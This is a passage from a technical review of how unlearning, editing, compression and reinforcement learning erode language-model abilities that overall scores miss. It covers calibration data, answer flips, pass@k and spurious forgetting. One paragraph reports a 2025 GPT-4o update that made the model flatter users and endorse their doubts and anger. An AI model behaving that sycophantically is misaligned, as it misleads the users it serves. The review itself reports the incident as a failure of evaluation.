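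where $m$ is the number of examples that count as neighbours and $\beta$ sets the strength. The closest examples enter training up to $1+\beta$ times as often as distant ones. Xu and colleagues compute the distances once, before unlearning, and found that the ranking hardly changed during training.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting facts about prominent people. The original model scored 87.6 on questions about neighbouring facts. With their reinforcement-learning method, neighbourhood sampling raised the score from 61.6 to 67.7 compared with ordinary sampling, and the model also forgot its targets slightly better. With a different training algorithm, the score rose from 65.3 to 71.1, but the model forgot its targets slightly less well. In both cases, closer probes recovered about a quarter of the loss. This is a useful gain from a change that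 adds almost no overhead, but most of the damage remained. They don't report how the reweighting alone affected more distant abilities, which now had a smaller share of the probes.

The same experiments also tested the KL penalty. Adding one on retained data raised the neighbour score from 72.1 to 73.7 for NPO and from 77.0 to 78.0 for a simpler variant, SimNPO, but lowered it from 79.8 to 75.5 for gradient ascent, where the model also forgot slightly more. MMLU scores stayed between 62.7 and 63.6 for every method, with or without the penalty, compared with 63.3 for the original model. MMLU alone would therefore have given a developer no reason to prefer one probe set to another.

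### When some loss is unavoidable

No choice of probes can help if the forget set and the retained data place contradictory demands on the weights. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when this happens in a single small step. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient of the average loss on the retained data. The developer wants a weight change $\Delta$ that raises the forget loss by at least $Q$, doesn't raise the retain loss, and is no longer than $R$:

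$$g_f\cdot\Delta\ge Q,\qquad g_r\cdot\Delta\le 0,\qquad \|\Delta\|\le R.$$

They prove that no such step exists exactly when

$$g_r\cdot g_f>\sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2-\frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}}.$$

The condition is easier to understand in terms of the angle $\varphi$ between the two gradients. If $\varphi$ is less than a right angle, a step that does not raise the retain loss can raise the forget loss by at most $R\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$, compared with $R\|g_f\|$ for an unrestricted step of the same length. A developer who wants half of the unrestricted maximum can avoid raising the retain loss only if the angle is at least 30 degrees. The required angle is smaller if the developer asks for less forgetting per step. When the two sets are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting raises the retain loss.

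Chen and colleagues confirmed in image classifiers that unlearning became harder as they made the forget set more like the retained data. It also became harder as unlearning went on, because fewer directions served both forgetting and retention. That would fit the late collapse in LLMU, where most of the damage coincided with the removal of the last two harmful answers, although nobody has measured the gradients there.

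Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on Llama 2 7B, which had to forget some of the invented authors in *TOFU*. The product $g_r\cdot g_f$ averaged 0.0004, or 0.0006 when the retained data included paraphrases of the forget set. They clip both gradients to a maximum length of 1 and say that the gradients are usually longer than that before clipping, so these values suggest that the two were nearly at right angles. If so, forgetting did not have to raise the average loss on retained data. Their method, HAMU, reduced that loss while raising the forget loss, even with the paraphrases present.

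The theorem concerns the *average* retain loss. A few neighbouring questions contribute little to an average over thousands of examples, so their answers can get worse while the average improves. One could apply the same condition to a single question by replacing $g_r$ with that question's gradient. For a question about distant history, the angle would probably be wide, and a suitable step should exist. For a harmless question that shares most of its wording and background facts with a forget text, the angle may be so narrow that any substantial forgetting damages the answer, even if the probe set includes that question.

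## Compressed and deployed models: losses that overall scores missed

Companies often compress a language model before they deploy it, so that it runs faster and needs less memory. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero. *Quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits, often four or eight instead of 16. Many methods choose the new weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to the originals on a probe set of a few hundred texts, known as calibration data. Compression is a useful comparison with editing and unlearning because developers don't intend it to change anything the model knows or does.

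### How compression uses its probe set

Let $W$ be a layer's original weight matrix, and let the columns of $X$ be the activations that enter the layer on the calibration text. GPTQ, a common quantisation method, and SparseGPT, a pruning method, look for a new matrix $\hat W$ that minimises

$$\|WX-\hat WX\|^2.$$

GPTQ restricts every entry of $\hat W$ to a coarse grid of values, while SparseGPT requires a set share of the entries to be zero. With $\Delta=\hat W-W$, the expression equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta XX^\top\Delta^\top)$, which is, up to a constant factor, MEMIT's penalty on changes to outputs on the sample. The calibration text therefore affects the objective only through its covariance, as in editing.

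An exact freeze would require $\Delta X=0$. With enough text there is no true null space, so only $\Delta=0$ would satisfy this, which would mean no compression. Some leakage is therefore unavoidable. Like MEMIT, the method puts most of it in directions that are weak in the sample.

*Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) describes how GPTQ does this. GPTQ rounds the columns of the matrix in turn, adjusting the remaining weights after each rounding to compensate for the error. Suppose a unit has two weights, both 0.4, and the grid allows only whole numbers. On the calibration text the two inputs are always equal, say both 1, so the original output is 0.8. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives two zeros and an error of 0.8. GPTQ instead rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output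 is then 1, with an error of 0.2.

On other text, the inputs might be 1 and −1. The original weights and plain rounding would then both give an output of 0, but GPTQ's weights would give −1 because they were fitted to the sample.

AWQ, another quantisation method, relies less on the sample. It uses the calibration text to find the inputs with the largest average activations, then scales up the corresponding weights so that rounding damages them less.

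### Changing only the calibration text

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) was the first extensive study of how the choice of calibration text affects compressed models. Performance varied substantially between calibration sets, although earlier work had suggested that the choice mattered little.

*Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) applied SparseGPT to models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, which write out long solutions. With 20 to 30 per cent of the weights removed, the models stayed close to their original scores on competition mathematics whatever the calibration text. With 50 per cent removed, models calibrated on web pages from C4 lost much more than models calibrated on their own worked solutions. The pattern was the same for code. Calibrating on the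 problems without the solutions helped only partly. This supports the earlier argument that a probe containing only a question leaves the later steps of the answer poorly protected.

*Think Before You Prune* (2025), a study of calibration data for reasoning models, found that using mathematical solutions instead of pre-training text raised accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.1 to 8.4 per cent, but the benefit did not carry over to other fields. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model scored 35.1 per cent when calibrated on its own reasoning, 10.7 more than when calibrated on the mathematical solutions. If that difference is in percentage points, the model calibrated on mathematics scored about 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

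*Think Before You Prune* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, studied pruning in stages. It found that solutions recorded from the original model become outdated as pruning proceeds, because the pruned model writes differently and so its activations no longer match the recorded ones. With only the original recordings, accuracy dropped sharply at around 40 per cent sparsity. The paper proposes having the partly pruned model write new solutions at several points during pruning.

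The choice of calibration data matters more for some quantisation methods than for others. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the subject of the data affected GPTQ but none of the other methods it tested. Chimoto and colleagues likewise found GPTQ more sensitive than AWQ. Both results make sense because GPTQ uses the calibration data to adjust almost every weight.

The random choice of calibration samples also affects results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gave GPTQ and AWQ identical calibration samples and repeated the comparison with five random draws from the same collection. In five of eight comparisons, changing the draw reversed which method scored higher. The gaps were small, but so are many reported differences between calibration sets, and a single draw isn't enough to establish differences that small.

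*Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) proposes calibrating on text that the model itself generates. Kwon and colleagues later took the same approach in editing. Chimoto and colleagues report that such text often matches or beats real data.

### Calibrating in other languages

Calibration sets are usually in English, even for multilingual models. Chimoto and colleagues translated the usual English text into four other languages and also built mixed-language sets, all with the same number of tokens. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores after 4-bit GPTQ quantisation, averaged over several test languages. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, XStoryCloze tests whether it can identify the right ending to a story, and Global MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

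| Calibration text | XNLI | XStoryCloze | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5 | 65.0 | 48.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| isiXhosa | 45.2 | 64.9 | 47.2 |
| Chinese | 45.2 | 65.5 | 49.3 |
| Ten languages in equal parts | 45.5 | 65.8 | 50.2 |
| All 112 languages in C4 | 45.5 | 65.6 | 50.5 |

The gains from mixed text are small. On Global MMLU, the best mixed set beat English by 1.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. The clearest effect was a 4.6-point drop when Swahili text replaced English. English wasn't an especially bad choice, and switching to another single language could lower scores.

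Perplexity improved more in some cases. Mixed text lowered Llama's average perplexity over ten languages by up to 3.52 with GPTQ, but by only 0.24 with AWQ, from 14.88 to 14.64. With AWQ, each language generally gained most from calibration text in that language, and isiXhosa text also helped the related languages Sotho and Zulu. However, French text with AWQ and Swahili text with GPTQ gave slightly worse average perplexity than English text.

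Better calibration reduces the loss from quantisation, which varies by language. Chimoto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and others, which found that performance fell most in languages with little training data and those not written in the Latin alphabet, and that automatic scores understated the damage.

### Rare facts go first

Research on uneven losses began with image classifiers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) recount in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that Hooker and others had shown compressed classifiers could become more biased while keeping their overall accuracy. Tropeano and Ruotsalo (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, found a similar pattern in BERT and BiLSTM, two older kinds of language model. Most of the loss from pruning was in a particular group of examples, and the average hid it. The effect was considerable for both common and rare classes, so class rarity doesn't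 fully explain it.

For current language models, the best evidence concerns rare facts. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways. Three were compression methods that use calibration text: GPTQ and the pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda. The other four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers. They then took facts that the undamaged models knew and checked how often each one survived.

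For capital cities, the number of times a country and its capital appear together in a public collection of training text predicted survival in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. For written answers to science questions, the answer's frequency had a correlation of 0.38 with survival. In a control task, the models looked up codes given in the prompt, which requires no stored knowledge, and the correlation was only 0.08.

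The facts that disappeared under random damage were largely the same ones that disappeared under compression. Survival under random damage correlated with survival under compression at 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. Random damage uses no calibration text, so an unrepresentative sample can't be the main reason that rare facts are lost first. They seem fragile under almost any disturbance. Low confidence doesn't explain this well, since the original model's preference for the right answer over the alternatives barely predicted which facts would survive compression. The experiments varied the method of damage but not the calibration text, so they don't show how much a sample rich in rare facts would help.

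An earlier study had concluded the opposite, that compression spares knowledge about obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci say the results conflict because the earlier study grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, while they looked at the frequency of the answer. In the capitals test, the capital's frequency predicted whether a fact survived compression when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not when they held the capital's constant.

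The order of loss was less predictable for long answers. On tests of reasoning, code, following instructions and calling software functions, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected position, and pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile. The choice of calibration text also made a large difference to reasoning, so it may matter more for long calculations than for isolated facts.

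Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found the same vulnerability when they rounded activations to four bits. They tuned each model's settings to keep perplexity low. In three of the four models, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent, while the number of correct answers to factual questions fell by 10 to 22 per cent. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only it knew as one that all four knew.

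Perplexity was still useful for comparing settings. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more factual accuracy. But perplexity understated the loss, because common patterns dominate ordinary text, so rare facts contribute very little to the average.

Reducing the rounding error can protect rare facts without a better sample. Before rounding, Sathyanarayanan and Xu multiply the activations by a matrix that spreads unusually large values over many coordinates. On Qwen3 4B, spreading these values over the whole vector instead of within separate blocks reduced the drop in TriviaQA score from 11.2 points to 6.0.

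### Level scores and changed answers

A total score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Compression makes 30 of the correct answers (6 per cent) wrong. It also changes 75 of the wrong answers (15 per cent), 30 of them to the correct option. The score is still 500, but 60 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another 45 have changed from one wrong option to another.

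These rates are realistic. When Dutta and colleagues quantised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to four bits with GPTQ, 6.1 per cent of its correct MMLU answers and 14.4 per cent of its wrong ones changed. Wrong answers change more often because the model is usually less sure of them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change the answer when the gap is smaller, and when a wrong answer changes, the new one is correct somewhat more often than chance would suggest.

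Dutta and colleagues tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, which they call *flips*. Only the gentlest scheme, an 8-bit version of GPTQ, caused very few. The share of flips on MMLU was closely related to the KL divergence between the original and quantised models' predictions, so a developer who can see only the answers can roughly estimate how much the predictions have changed.

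A flip doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost an ability, since it may have replaced one near-guess with another. Dutta and colleagues therefore also tested open-ended answers on MT-Bench. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. When they read its answers, they found new mistakes, such as listing pi among the variables in a set of equations. But some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the automatic judge. The evidence that flips matter to users is therefore stronger for the largest models.

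Singh repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using published answers to individual questions for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a task. The models had 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of flips was 12 per cent. Compression left accuracy unchanged in 145 pairings, but in 128 of these the model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

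Compression now causes fewer flips. The median share of flips was 13.7 per cent in community versions of models from 2023 and 4.8 per cent in newer releases from a single company. The change in accuracy shrank by the same factor, so the share of flips was about five times the change in accuracy in both groups.

Cancellation is less common for factual questions without answer options. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as they gained, presumably because disturbing a model rarely leads it to produce a name or date it didn't already know. The overall score on such questions therefore better reflects what the model has lost.

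### Would a small test notice?

The cancellation makes it possible to work out how large a test needs to be. Score each question −1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy is the average of these scores. If the true change is zero and a share $d$ of the answers flip, the standard error with $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

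A 100-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 points at Singh's median of 12 per cent, so a three-point loss would not stand out from chance variation. The standard error is still 2.2 points at the 4.8 per cent typical of newer releases.

Showing that a model has *not* changed by more than a chosen margin $m$ takes still more questions. For an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent error rate, Singh's formula is

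$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{m^2}.$$

For a margin of two points, this gives 1,855 questions at the median flip rate. MMLU requires 2,164, while GPQA requires 749 because fewer of its answers flip. With 100 questions at the median flip rate, the smallest margin a developer could expect to confirm is about 8.6 points. If the true change isn't zero, the test needs more questions.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the sources stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none released the individual answers for the tasks in question. The claims may be true, but readers can't check them properly. The scoring method can also affect a score more than compression does. On one unchanged model, a different rule for extracting the final answer from the same text raised the GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 per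 cent.

Choosing questions carefully may not make up for having few of them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks. Most of the methods learn from the complete results of other models. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of them. "Similar" means the new models came from the same pool as the known ones. "Stronger" means the known models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30 per cent.

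| Method | Similar, 50 questions | Similar, 200 questions | Stronger, 50 questions | Stronger, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Model of question difficulty (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Predictions corrected on the sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on a random sample of questions did better than most methods that used carefully selected questions when the models were similar, but it did far worse than a plain average for stronger models. AIPW was the only method that beat the plain average overall for stronger models, and its advantage nearly disappeared at 200 questions.

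A compressed model usually resembles its original, so these methods might estimate its average score quite well. But they rely on the new model's successes and failures following a familiar pattern, and losing one skill would break that pattern. A small random test may not include that skill, as the earlier calculation for rare skills showed.

Wang and Bagci found a more promising use for small tests. They measured a compressed model on four tasks to estimate how severely compression had damaged it, then combined this estimate with each ability's known fragility to predict accuracy on 12 other tasks. Their predictions were typically off by 11 to 12 points, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming that every ability declines equally. These predictions are too coarse to certify a model, but a developer can use them to decide which abilities to test first.

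### Losses that reached users

Companies have published several accounts of declines in their models that their own tests missed. None of these incidents involved a frozen probe set, so they are evidence about detecting losses, not about whether freezing responses prevents them.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer. In the third, a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic writes that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

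The routing fault shows how easily a sample can miss a rare problem. At first it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. If a tester had sent 100 random requests through the live system, there was a 45 per cent chance that none would have gone to the wrong server. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The company has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

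A larger test of the same kind would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch. This is the only one of these cases in which a company changed the model by further training. Among other changes, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

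In the 2026 case, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted in return for faster answers, but it later decided this was the wrong trade-off. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ (2026) also reports that Stella Laurenzo, in an outside audit of 6,852 session files, found a shift in Claude's behaviour.

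The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

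## Abilities that ordinary responses do not show

Most of the tests described so far give a model one attempt at each question, so they reveal little about its latent capabilities. Altering a model can preserve or change its ordinary responses, and can independently preserve or remove the ability behind them. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations, taken from experiments described below, none of which used a probe set.

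| | Ability kept | Ability reduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses kept** | After training on worked solutions, a small mathematics model solves more problems at the first attempt and also within 4,096 attempts | During long reinforcement learning, the first-attempt score stays level, but the model solves fewer problems within 256 attempts |
| **Responses lost** | After learning about new people, a model fails questions about earlier ones, but brief retraining restores the answers | A small memory network slowly loses old facts whose answers resemble the new ones, and undoing the main shift in its activations barely helps |

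Holding ordinary responses fixed keeps a model in the top row but does not determine the column.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers measure rare successes with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, averaged over its problems. Suppose an alteration lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The single-attempt score on that problem drops by about two points, but the chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from 99 to 12 per cent. If one problem in ten changed like this and the rest stayed the same, the benchmark's single-attempt score would fall by 0.2 points and its pass@256 by almost nine.

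A KL penalty gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it barely increases when a model loses an ability that depends on them. If every successful solution begins with a token whose probability falls from 2 to 0.05 per cent, the divergence at that position is about 0.054, or about 0.0001 per token over a 500-token solution.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The main evidence that steady scores can hide a loss of ability comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base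 models solved more when given tens or hundreds. In one run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. One base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it solved.

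The table's example of level scores comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of competition problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, the model's average single-attempt score on two other benchmarks went from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

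Their explanation is based on the eight solutions that training samples for each problem. If one of the eight is correct, that suggests the model solves the problem about an eighth of the time, which already makes pass@256 practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it still concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions.

Several replies dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. Wen and others argue that a success should count only if the reasoning is valid. Liu and others argue that longer training on more varied tasks extends what a model can solve. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer gain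 in a model for images and text. The base model never solved mazes with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns.

In 2026, researchers began to check whether the crossings were real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, required statistical support for both an early gain and a later loss. Nine public models were tested at the usual limits on answer length. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison, because base models often ran out of tokens before answering. The next table shows changes from the base model, in percentage points, on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

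| Trained model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The losses were concentrated in a small group of problems. After training, each of the two smaller models failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Only 11 or 12 problems went from no successes to at least one. Difficulty alone doesn't predict which problems are lost. The base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the trained models mostly repeated a single wrong answer. For nine of these problems from an earlier test, Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it finished correctly only 17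 per cent of the time.

Yang also trained several models from one base model. Supervised training on 1,405 worked solutions raised one model's single-attempt score by 12 points, and that model solved 24 more of 3,000 new problems than the base model within 4,096 attempts. Four models trained with reinforcement learning solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model within the same limit, though only one of those crossings met the strict standard. Smaller tests are harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference that one problem in a set of 30 would produce.

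Gains in what models can solve also look small. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their base models on physics and mathematics. It attributes most of the improvement to finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably. Solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting losses in the other direction.

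Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that when each solution strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any shift of probability among strategies that raises the average single-attempt score must make at least one problem harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, no problem has to become harder. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so it can't show whether training creates new strategies.

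There is evidence that reinforcement learning sometimes leaves a model unable to solve a few per cent of the problems it could solve before, even as its ordinary scores rise. The stronger claim, that it always narrows a model's abilities, has not held up. If 3 per cent of problems are affected, a random sample of 100 would contain about three of them, and a tester who had the model try each problem once might well see no change.

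### A direct test with stored answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether a probe set can prevent such losses. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries in SQL. Their probe set was 2,248 training questions that the original model had answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts. They stored a correct answer to each question and penalised the altered model for making those answers less probable. They applied reinforcement learning only to the remaining questions.

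The table gives the percentage of questions solved. The training questions came from Bird, a different SQL benchmark from Spider. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
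| Stored answers, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Stored answers, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

With forward KL, the stored answers prevented about half of the loss on Bird, two fifths of the loss on Spider and all of the loss in mathematics, even though the probe set contained no mathematics. The penalty itself appears to produce this benefit, because reducing its weight to a twentieth in the Jensen–Shannon version removed most of the benefit on both SQL benchmarks.

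When Li and colleagues used all 8,958 training questions as probes, the model solved 76.6 per cent of Bird within 16 attempts, more than the original model did. Its single-attempt score was 57.4, slightly below the score after training with no penalty, so the wider protection also reduced learning somewhat.

The direction of the KL divergence determines how heavily it penalises the loss of a rare answer. Forward KL, defined at the start, weights by the original model's probabilities, while reverse KL, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, weights by the altered model's. If an alteration completely removes an answer that the original gave 2 per cent of the time, and the probabilities of the other answers rise in proportion, forward KL is infinite but reverse KL is only 0.02. Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty barely changed the single-attempt score but greatly lowered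 pass@128. They presumably used reverse KL, so their result doesn't show that output matching in general fails.

Forward KL can also fail if the reward outweighs it. A derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that a less rewarded strategy keeps at most a fraction $\beta/\Delta_R$ of its original probability, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $\Delta_R$ is the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\Delta_R = 0.4$, a strategy the model used 2 per cent of the time falls to 0.05 per cent or less, as in the worked example. Li and colleagues partly avoided this conflict by applying no reward to the probe questions.

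Their results are the best direct evidence that a probe set can protect more than a model's first answer. They don't show that it protects very rare successes, since most of the tests allowed only 8 or 16 attempts. Some of the mathematics loss may also have come from changes in how the SQL-trained models presented their answers, and those changes would be easier to prevent than a loss of mathematical skill.

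### Lost responses that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which a model stops giving the right answers but still has the knowledge. They trained a model on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps.

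To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for the model at step 150, and to 96 per cent for the model at the end of training. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the facts must have survived. They call the apparent loss *spurious forgetting*, and think it happens because the model loses its ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

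They also saw signs of it on TRACE, a series of eight real tasks that includes mathematics and code completion. Accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero while the model learned another, then rebounded during later training. In some cases, a better prompt may be enough to bring the ability back. A 2024 study by Kotha and others found that this worked for other capabilities that fine-tuning had seemed to remove.

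Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how a model can stop recalling a fact and later recall it again. They trained a model on invented people, and then on new people whose answers overlapped with only part of the old data. Recall of the old data outside that overlap collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then declined slowly.

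They reproduced this pattern in a small memory network in which every fact has a key of the form

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The component $\mu$ is common to all facts, and each $e_i$ is specific to one fact. Any two keys therefore overlap by about $\alpha$, and learning the new facts pushes the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. This shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones, but it barely changes the differences between the old facts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, training undoes most of the shift because of a step that rescales the activations to a fixed length. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

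When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the first layer's weight update that acted on $\mu$, recall of the hidden facts returned almost completely. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update, which is a null-space projection, also restored old facts without reducing accuracy on the new ones. Every key in a probe set of old facts would contain $\mu$, so an activation constraint should be able to prevent this kind of collapse. However, Palit and colleagues used the projection to test their explanation, not as a probe-set method.

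The mechanism may also apply to neighbouring facts in knowledge editing. Park and colleagues traced most of AlphaEdit's effect on these facts to a component that the keys of different subjects share. Some of the neighbouring facts that edited models got wrong may therefore be hidden rather than erased.

### Did edited models lose mathematics or only its format?

The same question arises for the collapse of mathematics and code after editing. Qwen3 lost almost its entire GSM8K score after 5,000 single AlphaEdit edits with a Wikipedia sample. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether the edits destroyed the underlying logic or only formatting, such as code syntax and the step-by-step layout of a solution. They point out that the ability is useless in practice either way, but if only the formatting was lost, a few examples might repair the model, and the Wikipedia sample protected more than the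 scores reflect.

In the Null-Basis LoRA experiments, scores on competition mathematics fell almost to zero after ordinary training on short answers but not after training on software tools, which suggests that format can matter a great deal. But the edited Qwen3 also lost nearly half of its MMLU score, and multiple-choice questions do not need long solutions, so the edits probably did more than disrupt the layout of calculations.

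A recovery test is harder to interpret for mathematics than for invented birthdays, because an edited model that solves new problems after retraining on 1,000 others may have relearned the skill rather than kept it. One way to tell is to retrain the model on solutions to trivial sums, which show the format but contain almost no difficult reasoning. Another is to compare how quickly the edited model improves with how quickly a similar model that never had the skill learns it. A third is to sample many solutions from the edited model without retraining it. Even rare correct solutions with valid reasoning would show that some of the ability remained.

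### What else a method could hold fixed

The latent capabilities a probe set could protect depend partly on what it preserves about each example. The table separates direct tests of probe-set methods from evidence from other kinds of training.

| Held fixed | Latent capability it could protect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of stored answers | success within several attempts on similar problems, and perhaps on others | direct: Li and colleagues |
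| All next-token probabilities | rare choices at positions in the probe texts | carried over from the results on stored answers |
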